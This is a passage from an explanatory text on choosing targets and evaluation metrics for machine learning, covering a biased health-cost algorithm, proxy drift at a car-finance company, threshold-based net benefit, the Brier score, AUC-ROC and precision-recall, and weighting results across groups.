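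How researchers choose test items can also weaken a benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school-level word problems. They found no error analysis and no protection against models having seen the questions in training, yet judged it generally valid for school mathematics. They were less sure about using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Their review also leaves out benchmarks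 that companies released without a conference paper.

### A health programme that predicted cost

A poor proxy can do much more damage when it determines who gets help. American health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

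The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Cost was a plausible proxy because sicker people generally cost more, the programme was partly meant to save money, and insurers record costs carefully. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

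Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software in this way, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its predictions, the target it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

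Yet the software predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. Software that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill black patients were, and no test of cost prediction could have revealed this.

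To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the black share of patients the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

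Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
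| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients would choose the model trained on total cost. But these programmes mainly work by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and total cost is a poor label for that purpose. The model trained on avoidable costs finds more of those costs, and even the model trained on chronic conditions finds nearly as many as the total-cost model. If the developers had written down which costs the programme could prevent, they would have had a reason to try a different label.

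The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The comparison used existing records, so it doesn't show that patients became healthier. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, and it probably misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

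### How teams settle on a target

Cost was easy to obtain, and teams often choose a target for that reason. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how this happened at a company it calls CarCorp. One of the two researchers spent six months working with the data science team of CarCorp's parent company. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

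The staff disagreed about what made a good lead, but settled on someone a particular dealer could finance. The task was then to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team chose credit scores as a substitute. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Since a score above 500 was thought to greatly improve a person's chances of approval, the task became predicting whose score was above 500.

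Even this failed. Many people had scores between 476 and 525, on either side of the cut-off, and the best models did little better than chance. The team considered buying better data but could not tell in advance whether it would help, and the company halted the project two months later. By then a business analyst was blaming the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, although the original aim had been to please dealers.

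Each substitution was a sensible response to a shortage of data, but together they changed who could benefit. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas the credit-score rule would have dropped everyone it placed below 500, including people some dealers would have accepted. Passi and Barocas do not think matching was clearly fairer, since it would have repeated any prejudice in dealers' past decisions. They report that nobody on the team discussed these consequences. This is a single project, though they saw similar behaviour in other projects at the company.

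A team can guard against this drift by keeping the original statement of purpose and comparing each new target with it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* suggests testing a proposed target's predictive validity by checking whether it predicts other outcomes related to the goal. CarCorp could have checked how often the few dealers who shared their decisions financed people with scores below 500.

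### When no target fits

Changing the label worked for the health programme because a better one was available. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that redesigning the system will not remove the problem for a whole class of decisions, which they call predictive optimisation. They define it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. The fraud filter falls outside the definition because it classifies payments rather than predicting a person's future.

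Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight in detail. They found at least partial evidence that each of seven objections applied to all eight examples. Some of the objections concern unreliable predictions, unequal errors between groups, people gaming the system and the difficulty of appealing. Two directly concern the choice of target.

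The target a model predicts may not match the construct it is meant to capture. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their records show arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch.

The other would apply even to a perfect target, because knowing what will happen to someone is not enough to decide what to do about it. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring would help only the first. The decision may also change the outcome. Setting a higher bail because a model predicts reoffending can make reoffending more likely. One algorithm for predicting hospital readmission learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk, but this was because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care. If a hospital gave them less care because of this prediction,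 it would remove the reason the prediction had been accurate.

In a partial defense of prediction, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem this simple.

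A better reply is to compare the model with what would happen without it. A hospital with limited places would still have to choose patients. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang compared algorithms with the rules that governments use to allocate benefits, and they point out that officials seldom state the goals of such rules precisely or test whether the rules achieve them. Human judgement is also often inconsistent. A model has an explicit target that other people can examine and replace, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their case that biases due to labels "are fixable". Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules too, and that simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

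The reply is convincing about mismatched targets, at least where someone can find a better label, but it does much less to answer the objection about what to do with a prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a question of cause and effect. Hospitals turn it into a prediction problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, and a better measure of sickness doesn't test that assumption.

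However, eight applications chosen for their importance cannot show that every application fails. In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", which would require developers to justify each use. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the narrower claim that it fails "on its own terms". Asking developers for a justification is reasonable under either claim, since they are best placed to say what their target leaves out.

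*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) proposes moving from isolated prediction tasks to designing and evaluating the whole intervention. For the college, that would mean asking which students stay enrolled because of tutoring. Dropout records alone can't show this, so the college would have to compare similar students with and without a tutor.

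## Weighing one kind of error against another

A model with a well-chosen target still makes mistakes. The bank's choice between its two fraud models depended on c, the harm of a missed fraud relative to a wrongly blocked payment. The bank can also use c to set its threshold for blocking payments. Much of the research on weighing the two kinds of error comes from medicine, where a false positive may lead to a needless biopsy and a false negative may leave a cancer untreated.

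### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to send a patient for a biopsy, and the patient has cancer with probability p. Count a needless biopsy as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as c units. If the doctor orders the biopsy, the expected harm is 1 − p, because the biopsy is needless only if the patient is healthy. If she doesn't, the expected harm is cp. The biopsy is the better choice when 1 − p is less than cp, which happens when p is above

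t = 1 / (1 + c).

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 10% if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and 5% if it is 19 times as bad. Solving the formula for c gives c = (1 − t) / t, so a doctor who orders biopsies at a 10% risk acts as if a missed cancer were nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, even if she has never thought of it that way. Doctors may find it easier to name a threshold than a ratio. Assel and Vickers (2025) point out in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* that a doctor who cannot say what risk would justify a biopsy has no use for a model that predicts the risk.

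The harm of a missed cancer here means how much worse off a patient with cancer is without the biopsy than with it, and the harm of a needless biopsy means how much worse off a healthy patient is with the biopsy than without it. The formula therefore includes all four outcomes, but not how common the cancer is. When the cancer is rare, most patients have a lower probability of having it, so fewer of them reach the threshold, but missing a cancer is no less harmful.

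The formula works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease, and likewise for every other level of risk. Flores and colleagues prove that for a calibrated model, the formula's threshold gives the lowest total harm.

Calibration often fails in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more advanced surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. Given the relative harms of the two errors that justify a 10% threshold, a cut-off of 6% did the least harm in these data. Correcting the probabilities raised recall but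 lowered accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold. A team that used either accuracy or F1 to choose between the two versions would have kept the one with the worse probabilities.

Some teams avoid discussing how harmful each kind of error is by choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic. A common choice is the Youden index, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of healthy people the model correctly calls healthy. Van Calster and colleagues object that this amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence. If 2% of patients are ill, a missed case then counts as much as 49 false alarms, with no medical reason for that ratio. A rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers" has a similar problem, because it could require two false alarms per cancer in one hospital and two hundred in another.

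### A screening example

Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. It can use either of two models with fixed thresholds, also called A and B here, or skip the screening and treat everyone as healthy.

| | Model A | Model B | Call everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| Ill people missed | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 49 | 784 | 0 |
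| Accuracy | 98.5% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | – |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.0097 | 0.0139 | 0 |

Model A has better accuracy and a better F1. Yet calling everyone healthy is also more accurate than model B, although it finds nobody.

Switching from A to B finds 80 more ill people and causes 735 more false alarms, or about 9.2 for each extra person found. B is better if a missed case is worse than about 9.2 false alarms. If the illness is a curable cancer, most people would probably choose B when a false alarm leads to a second blood test, but they might choose A when it leads to major surgery.

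Net benefit puts this comparison into a single number. It is the share of people who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives weighted by their relative harm:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of people tested, and t / (1 − t) equals 1 / c. At a 5% threshold, a false alarm does 1/19 as much harm as a missed case, so model B scores 0.0180 − 0.0784 / 19 = 0.0139. It is as useful to the clinic as a test that finds 139 of the 200 ill people with no false alarms, while model A is as useful as one that finds 97 with no false alarms.

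A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and adds lines for the two default policies of treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. For the clinic, some points on the curve are:

| Threshold | Harm of a missed case, in false alarms | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.0099 | 0.0164 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0097 | 0.0139 | −0.0316 |
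| 10% | 9 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | −0.0889 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0088 | −0.0016 | −0.2250 |

The two models' curves cross at a threshold of about 9.8%. At thresholds above 18.7%, model B's precision, the clinic would do better to screen nobody than to use B. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies across the 5% to 40% range that clinicians considered reasonable. The gain was modest at 10%, where the net benefit calculated from the counts was 0.443 for ADNEX and 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery.

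Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend a closely related measure, the expected cost, which adds up the harm of all the errors. They divide it by the expected cost of the best policy that ignores the inputs, so a value above 1 means the model is worse than no model. With c at 19, the best such policy for the clinic is to treat everyone as healthy. Model A causes 51% as much harm as that policy, and model B causes 31% as much. Expected cost and net benefit always rank fixed sets of yes/no answers in the same order if they weigh the errors the same way.

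### The costs that common metrics imply

Ranking models by accuracy sets c at 1, and the other common metrics weigh the errors in their own ways.

| Metric | How much a missed case counts, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The same |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) | As the ratio of healthy to ill people; 49 times in the clinic |
| F1 | At least as much, and more when the best achievable F1 is low |
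| AUC-ROC | A mixture of ratios that depends on the model's own scores |
| Brier score | Every ratio, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally |
| Log loss | Every ratio, with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 |
| Net benefit | The one ratio that the user states |

F1 is popular for rare conditions because, unlike accuracy, it leaves out the many healthy people a model correctly classifies. But the weight it gives a missed case relative to a false alarm changes with the quality of the model. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated model, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the model can reach. For a model that can reach 0.6, that threshold is 30%, which means that a missed case counts as much as about 2.3 false alarms. For one that can reach only 0.2, it is 10%, so a missed case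 counts as much as nine. This is hard to justify, because the harm of missing a case doesn't depend on how good the model is. In the clinic, F1 would rank B above A only if B caused fewer than about 2.5 extra false alarms for each extra person it found.

Assel and Vickers tested F1 on an imaginary cancer that 20% of patients have, assuming doctors would do up to ten biopsies to find one case. They compared four tests with different balances of recall and specificity. A test with 99% recall and 47% specificity had the highest net benefit at the corresponding 10% threshold, 0.151, but an F1 of only 0.48. A test that missed 40% of the cancers had the best F1, 0.60, but a net benefit of only 0.111.

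A general version of the formula, Fβ, lets users give recall more weight by raising β above 1, but few do so. A search of the medical database PubMed returned 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score". Assel and Vickers also found that no fixed β solves the problem. With β set to 3, the score ranked the four tests correctly when 20% of patients had cancer. When 12.5% had it, the score still ranked the test with 99% recall first, although that test now required about 11 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, compared with a more specific test.

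In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that the AUC-ROC of a calibrated model reflects its average harm over many thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how many cases receive that score. Two models give different scores to the same patients, so the AUC-ROC weighs missed cases and false alarms differently for each. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) compares this to choosing a measuring instrument according to the object being measured. As a remedy, Hand proposed the H measure, which applies the same distribution of error weights to every model. He suggested reporting it once with a distribution based on the researcher's own beliefs about how harmful each error is and once with a standard distribution. Even the standard distribution is open to argument, and the 2012 paper replaced it with one that treats the two errors unequally when one class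 is rare.

*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of ROC analysis reject Hand's assumptions as unnatural and have shown that the AUC-ROC is consistent under slightly different ones. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC-ROC as a measure of ranking, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They add that an AUC-ROC, however high, cannot show that a model is useful. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC-ROC at 0.91, but every woman would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Hand's objection therefore matters most when someone uses the AUC-ROC to choose a model that will operate at a threshold.

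The Brier score and log loss also average over thresholds, but with fixed weights. Suppose a model gives an ill patient a probability p of being ill. A doctor who uses any threshold t above p will miss the illness. If a missed case counts as 1 − t units of harm and a false alarm as t units, their ratio matches the one that t implies. Adding up the harm over all thresholds from p to 1 gives (1 − p)² / 2, half of this patient's contribution to the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1 / (t(1 − t)) changes the total to −ln p, the log loss. That weight is about 25 times as large at a 1% threshold as at 50%, so log loss suits cases where one error may be far worse than the other.

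### Quotas and uncertain thresholds

Flores and colleagues use these results to match metrics to deployment contexts. In their scheme, the metric depends on whether the user can decide each case separately or has to share out a fixed number of places, and on whether developers know the threshold when they choose the model.

| | Each case decided separately | Cases share a quota of K places |
|---|---|---|
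| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top K cases |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC-ROC or the area under the precision-recall curve |

A bank that texts customers about suspicious payments can decide each case separately, because sending one text doesn't prevent it from sending another. If a clerk must check the payments and has time for only 200 a day, the 200th-highest score acts as the threshold. Costs then no longer affect the choice of model. When the number of payments checked, K, is fixed, precision, recall and net benefit among the top K all rank models identically, since each depends only on how many fraudulent payments the top K contains.

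The AUC-ROC is easier to defend when the size of the quota varies. Picking a threshold at random from the model's scores is equivalent to picking a quota at random, anywhere from nobody to everybody. Even then, the AUC-ROC includes quotas that no hospital or bank would set. Ranking metrics also don't show whether K is a sensible number. If only 50 payments a day are suspicious enough to justify a check, filling the other 150 places wastes the clerk's time.

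Flores and colleagues argue that most real deployments involve separate decisions and an uncertain threshold, for which they recommend the Brier score or log loss. In their survey of 2024 conferences, fewer than 15% of the papers on yes/no classifiers used either metric. The survey covered the metrics researchers report, not how people use the models, so the claim about deployments rests on judgement. Their broader point is still useful, because a team can usually say whether it has a quota even if it can't agree on costs. The same reasoning applies to systems that may decline to answer. *On the Value of ML Models* (Casati, Noël and Yang, 2021) derives a minimum confidence for such systems from the penalty for a wrong answer.

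### Decision curves against the Brier score

Supporters of decision curves had already criticised the Brier score as a guide to medical decisions. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagined a disease that affects 20% of patients, kills them if doctors miss it and responds to a mild treatment. One test has 95% recall and 50% specificity, and another has 50% recall and 95% specificity. Doctors should clearly prefer the test with high recall. Its net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the other test, but its Brier score is much worse, at 0.41 compared with 0.14 (lower is better).

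Part of that gap arises because the Brier score treats a yes/no result as a probability of 1 or 0. But the ranking stays the same when each result is replaced by the actual share of patients with that result who are ill. The Brier score can also misrank models that return probabilities. A model that overestimated everyone's risk had a worse score than one that underestimated it (0.171 compared with 0.154), although overestimates do less harm here. These calculations use invented cases, but they are enough to show that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better decisions.

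*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a smaller example. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1000 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, where lower is better. With a treatment threshold of 5%, the forecast of 0% leads to the wrong decision despite its better score, and the forecast of 25% leads to the right one.

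The problem is that half of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a missed case. Nobody would rank the errors that way for a deadly disease with a mild treatment. Assel and colleagues do not reject the Brier score altogether, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of the range but keep the averaging. Their bounded Brier score averages the harm only over thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, chosen by people who know the decision. To compute it, an analyst:

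1. replaces every prediction below a with a, and every prediction above b with b;
2. takes the mean squared error of these predictions;
3. subtracts the error that would remain if the predictions were the true answers, limited to the same range;
4. divides the result by b − a.

If all plausible thresholds are between 5% and 20%, predictions of 30% and 60% lead to the same decision, so the bounded score treats them alike. When Flores and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison, the bounded score ranked the tests and models in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold.

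The bounded Brier score was also applied to predictions of breast cancer, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Sources put the risk threshold for offering it at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model adjusted to work well near 2% had a worse ordinary Brier score than an unadjusted one (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but a better bounded score between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 compared with 0.000662). This is a single dataset, but it shows that the range of thresholds used for scoring can affect which model a hospital buys.

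An alternative is to average net benefit over the same range. Flores and colleagues object that net benefit holds the value of finding an ill patient constant and varies the harm of a false alarm. Patients with prostate cancer may agree about how bad death is but disagree about the side effects of treatment, so the value of treating an ill patient varies too. The two scales differ by a factor of 1 / (1 − t). This factor changes only from 1.02 to 1.03 across the tamoxifen range, so the objection matters little in practice there, but the factor grows from 1.05 to 1.67 across the ADNEX range.

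The bounded score removes the main defect that Assel and colleagues identified, but a team still has to justify the limits it chooses. Model B is better if the clinic averages the harm evenly over thresholds from 5% to 10%, but model A is better if the range extends to 20%. A decision curve would show the clinic that the two models' curves cross at 9.8%, which an average hides. The average is most useful when software has to compare so many models that nobody can inspect a curve for each.

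### Rare conditions and precision-recall curves

Many researchers treat rarity as a reason to replace the AUC-ROC with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Liu and colleagues give the usual argument that, when healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones, many false alarms can still be a small share of the healthy. In the clinic, model B wrongly flags only 8% of healthy people, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, makes the same argument when it sets out its metrics.

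McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that the precision-recall area is generally better than the AUC-ROC for rare conditions. They show that the two metrics weight improvements in ranking differently. Suppose a model ranks 100 people by risk, and the only two who are ill are in 2nd and 51st place. Moving either up one place, past a healthy person, raises the AUC-ROC by 0.005. Average precision, the usual estimate of the precision-recall area, rises by 0.25 when the first moves from 2nd to 1st, but by only 0.0004 when the other moves from 51st to 50th.

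The precision-recall area suits a drug company that can afford to test only a few molecules, because the company needs the top of its list to be right. A clinic that wants to miss as few cancers as possible uses a low threshold, so it needs improvements further down the list. Useful molecules and cancers are both rare, so rarity alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Van Calster and colleagues likewise warn against confusing how rare a condition is with how much each error matters.

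Favoring the top of the list can also harm groups where the condition is less common, because fewer of their members have high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other with 1%, and repeatedly kept whichever change most improved the metric. Choosing changes by the precision-recall area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Choosing them by the AUC-ROC improved the rankings within both groups.

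The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where prevalence was similar, but the bias towards the group with the higher prevalence grew with the difference in prevalence. The supporting theorem also assumes perfect calibration in one group. The theorem and experiments are good reason to check results for each group, though they don't show that using the precision-recall area always makes a model less fair.

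The claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than AUC-ROC for rare conditions has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers, of which 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that never made the claim. Liu and colleagues are still right to warn readers about false alarms, since a model with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 can have very low precision. A clinic can see this more directly from the number of false alarms for each person correctly identified.

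### Choosing metrics for medical images

Medical imaging adds the problem of deciding what counts as one error. When a model has to outline every tumour in a scan, its developers can count errors by voxel (a tiny volume element), by tumour or by patient. Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 voxels and four of 10 voxels each. A model that outlines only the large one finds 96% of the tumour voxels but just one of the five tumours. If the small tumours are new and treatable, missing them is the most important failure, and counting voxels hides it.

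*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), written by a large group of specialists, aims to replace habit with a procedure for choosing metrics. It distinguishes three kinds of mistake. A team may misclassify the task, for example by treating tumour detection as tumour outlining. It may choose a metric that doesn't suit the data, or apply a suitable metric badly, for example by ignoring that several images come from the same patient.

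The procedure starts with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task. The team first decides whether the model must classify a whole image, detect objects, label every pixel or outline each object separately. It then answers questions such as whether exact boundaries matter, whether some structures are very small and whether an image might contain nothing to find. The team uses these answers to follow a decision tree to a set of suitable metrics, then gets warnings about known problems and guidance on applying the metrics to its own data.

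Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, advise against relying on any one metric. A measure of overlap between the model's outline and an expert's can miss errors of shape, while a measure of the boundary can miss a hole in the middle, so the two complement each other. Adding metrics doesn't help if they measure the same thing. The Dice coefficient, a popular measure of overlap, is the same as F1, yet three imaging competitions between 2018 and 2022 based their rankings on two identical metrics. More than half of the competitions in that period gave no reason for their choice of metric, and a quarter justified it by saying the metric was common.

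Reinke and colleagues also warn that accuracy can make the same model look very different on datasets with different prevalence. They point to balanced accuracy and expected cost as ways to compare results across datasets, which helps in judging whether a model works equally well in two places. A hospital deciding whether to use the model should still consider its own prevalence, because a test worth using where 20% of patients are ill may cause too many needless biopsies where 2% are.

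More than 70 experts developed the framework through a Delphi process, in which specialists answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree. Their agreement is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it isn't evidence that teams who follow the procedure build more useful tools. The fingerprint is also more useful for describing the images than for deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. A team can establish that small tumours matter without knowing how many false alarms it should accept to find one.

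### When the costs are unknown, disputed or personal

Developers may not know how much harm each kind of error would do because they don't know how their program will be used. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of speaker verification, in which a program decides whether two recordings have the same voice. A false match could be disastrous for a bank that uses the program to let people into their accounts, but only a nuisance for someone searching an archive. For a program meant for both uses, they recommend producing good probabilities, judging these by log loss or the Brier score, and letting each user set a threshold. The bank still has to do its own evaluation once it knows how much harm each kind of error would do.

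Sometimes the use is clear but people disagree about how to weigh the harms. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, which means that a missed cancer counted as much as 19 needless operations to some and 1.5 to others. A decision curve can show whether such a disagreement affects the choice before anyone has to decide whose judgement should count. For ADNEX it did not, because the model beat both default policies across that range. The clinic's choice between A and B does depend on how the errors are weighed, so its staff would have to discuss the weighting.

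The harm from each kind of error may also differ from patient to patient. Assel and Vickers compare a healthy young person who is worried about cancer with an older one who has other illnesses and dislikes invasive procedures. The younger patient might reasonably want a biopsy at a much lower risk of cancer. As in Jeffrey's vaccine example, reporting probabilities lets each apply a different threshold.

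Different thresholds do not fully solve this, because patients also differ in how much they could gain. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit assumes the benefits and harms of treatment don't vary much between patients, except because of their preferences. An older patient may gain little from finding a slow-growing cancer, even if they fear the disease as much as a younger patient does. A single net benefit for the whole clinic would then overstate how much screening helps older patients, and the clinic would need to estimate the effect of treatment at different ages to correct the figure.

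## Combining scores across cases and people

The clinic's net benefit, like accuracy, is an average over everyone tested. Each person counts equally, so a group's influence on the score depends on its size. If older patients make up a tenth of the clinic's patients, a model that gains one percentage point of accuracy among younger patients can lose almost nine points among older ones and still have higher overall accuracy than before.

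The app that identifies groceries for blind people raises the same problem. Suppose its developers test three models on 1,000 photos: 900 of common groceries, 80 of foods from less common cuisines, and 20 of foods that could cause an allergic reaction if the app misidentified them.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common groceries (900 photos) | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| Less common cuisines (80 photos) | 70% | 90% | 75% |
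| Allergy risks (20 photos) | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Average over all photos | 94.1% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| Average of the three types | 75.7% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Lowest of the three types | 60% | 85% | 75% |

Model X scores higher on average over all photos, although it gets eight of the 20 allergy photos wrong. Even a model that failed on all 20 would lose only two points. The weight given to allergies depends on how many photos of each kind the developers happened to collect, so allergies can count for this little without anyone deciding that they should.

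### Alternatives to the plain average

The developers could count each allergy mistake as w ordinary mistakes. The total harm is then 51 + 8w for model X, 71 + 3w for Y and 110 for Z, which makes no allergy mistakes. X is best if w is below 4, Y if it is between 4 and 13, and Z if it is above 13. They could also judge each model by its worst type of photo, or set a minimum standard that every acceptable model has to meet, and each of these three rules reflects a view about what people owe one another.

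| Rule | Model chosen | Moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | X | Small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few |
| Average with w = 10 | Y | Severe harms count for more, but enough minor ones can outweigh them |
| Highest score on the worst type | Y | Whoever is served worst comes first |
| At least 95% on allergy photos, then the best average | Z | Everyone is entitled to some protection, whatever others would gain without it |

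Hutchinson and colleagues associate averaging with seeking the greatest good for the greatest number. They suggest borrowing rules from the study of fair division that give more weight to the people with the worst outcomes. The most extreme of these rules, maximin, considers only the worst-off group, which can lead to much worse results for everyone else. A model that scored 86% on all three types would beat Y under maximin, although it would make twice as many mistakes on common groceries.

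Maximin is different from trying to make groups equal. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, call a measure Rawlsian if it is based on the losses of the worst-off group, and egalitarian if it is based on the gap between groups. A developer can close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. For example, a model that scored 60% on every type of photo would have no gap, yet it would be no better than X for anyone and much worse for most users.

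A minimum standard prevents a group's results from being outweighed by everyone else's, but a model that narrowly misses it still fails. A model that scores 94% on allergy photos is rejected however well it does otherwise, and a team may find that no model passes. When the potential harm is serious, that may be the right result, because the app should not be released yet.

Developers can also report each type separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation, and leave the choice to whoever uses the results. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, on the assumption that mistakes affect people unequally until someone shows otherwise. The categories can also be something other than social groups. For example, it is more dangerous for a car's vision system to miss a pedestrian crossing the road than one on the pavement, but a single detection rate combines the two.

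The main practical difficulty is that the categories of greatest concern often have the fewest test cases. Model Z got all 20 allergy photos right, but a model with a true accuracy of 86% would do so about one time in 20. Worst-group scores are especially unreliable when there are many small groups. If a model is 90% accurate for each of 20 groups and developers test it on 50 cases from each, the lowest score will typically be about 82% by chance. A team that cares about rare cases therefore needs to make them a larger share of the test set than they are of ordinary use, and can correct for this when it calculates an overall average.

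### The mix of easy and hard questions

Test cases also differ in difficulty, so an average score depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose one language model answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and another answers 90% and 60%. On a test with 90% easy questions, the first model wins by 89.5% to 87%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the second wins by 75% to 67.5%. The first model ranks higher only when easy questions make up more than 80% of the test.

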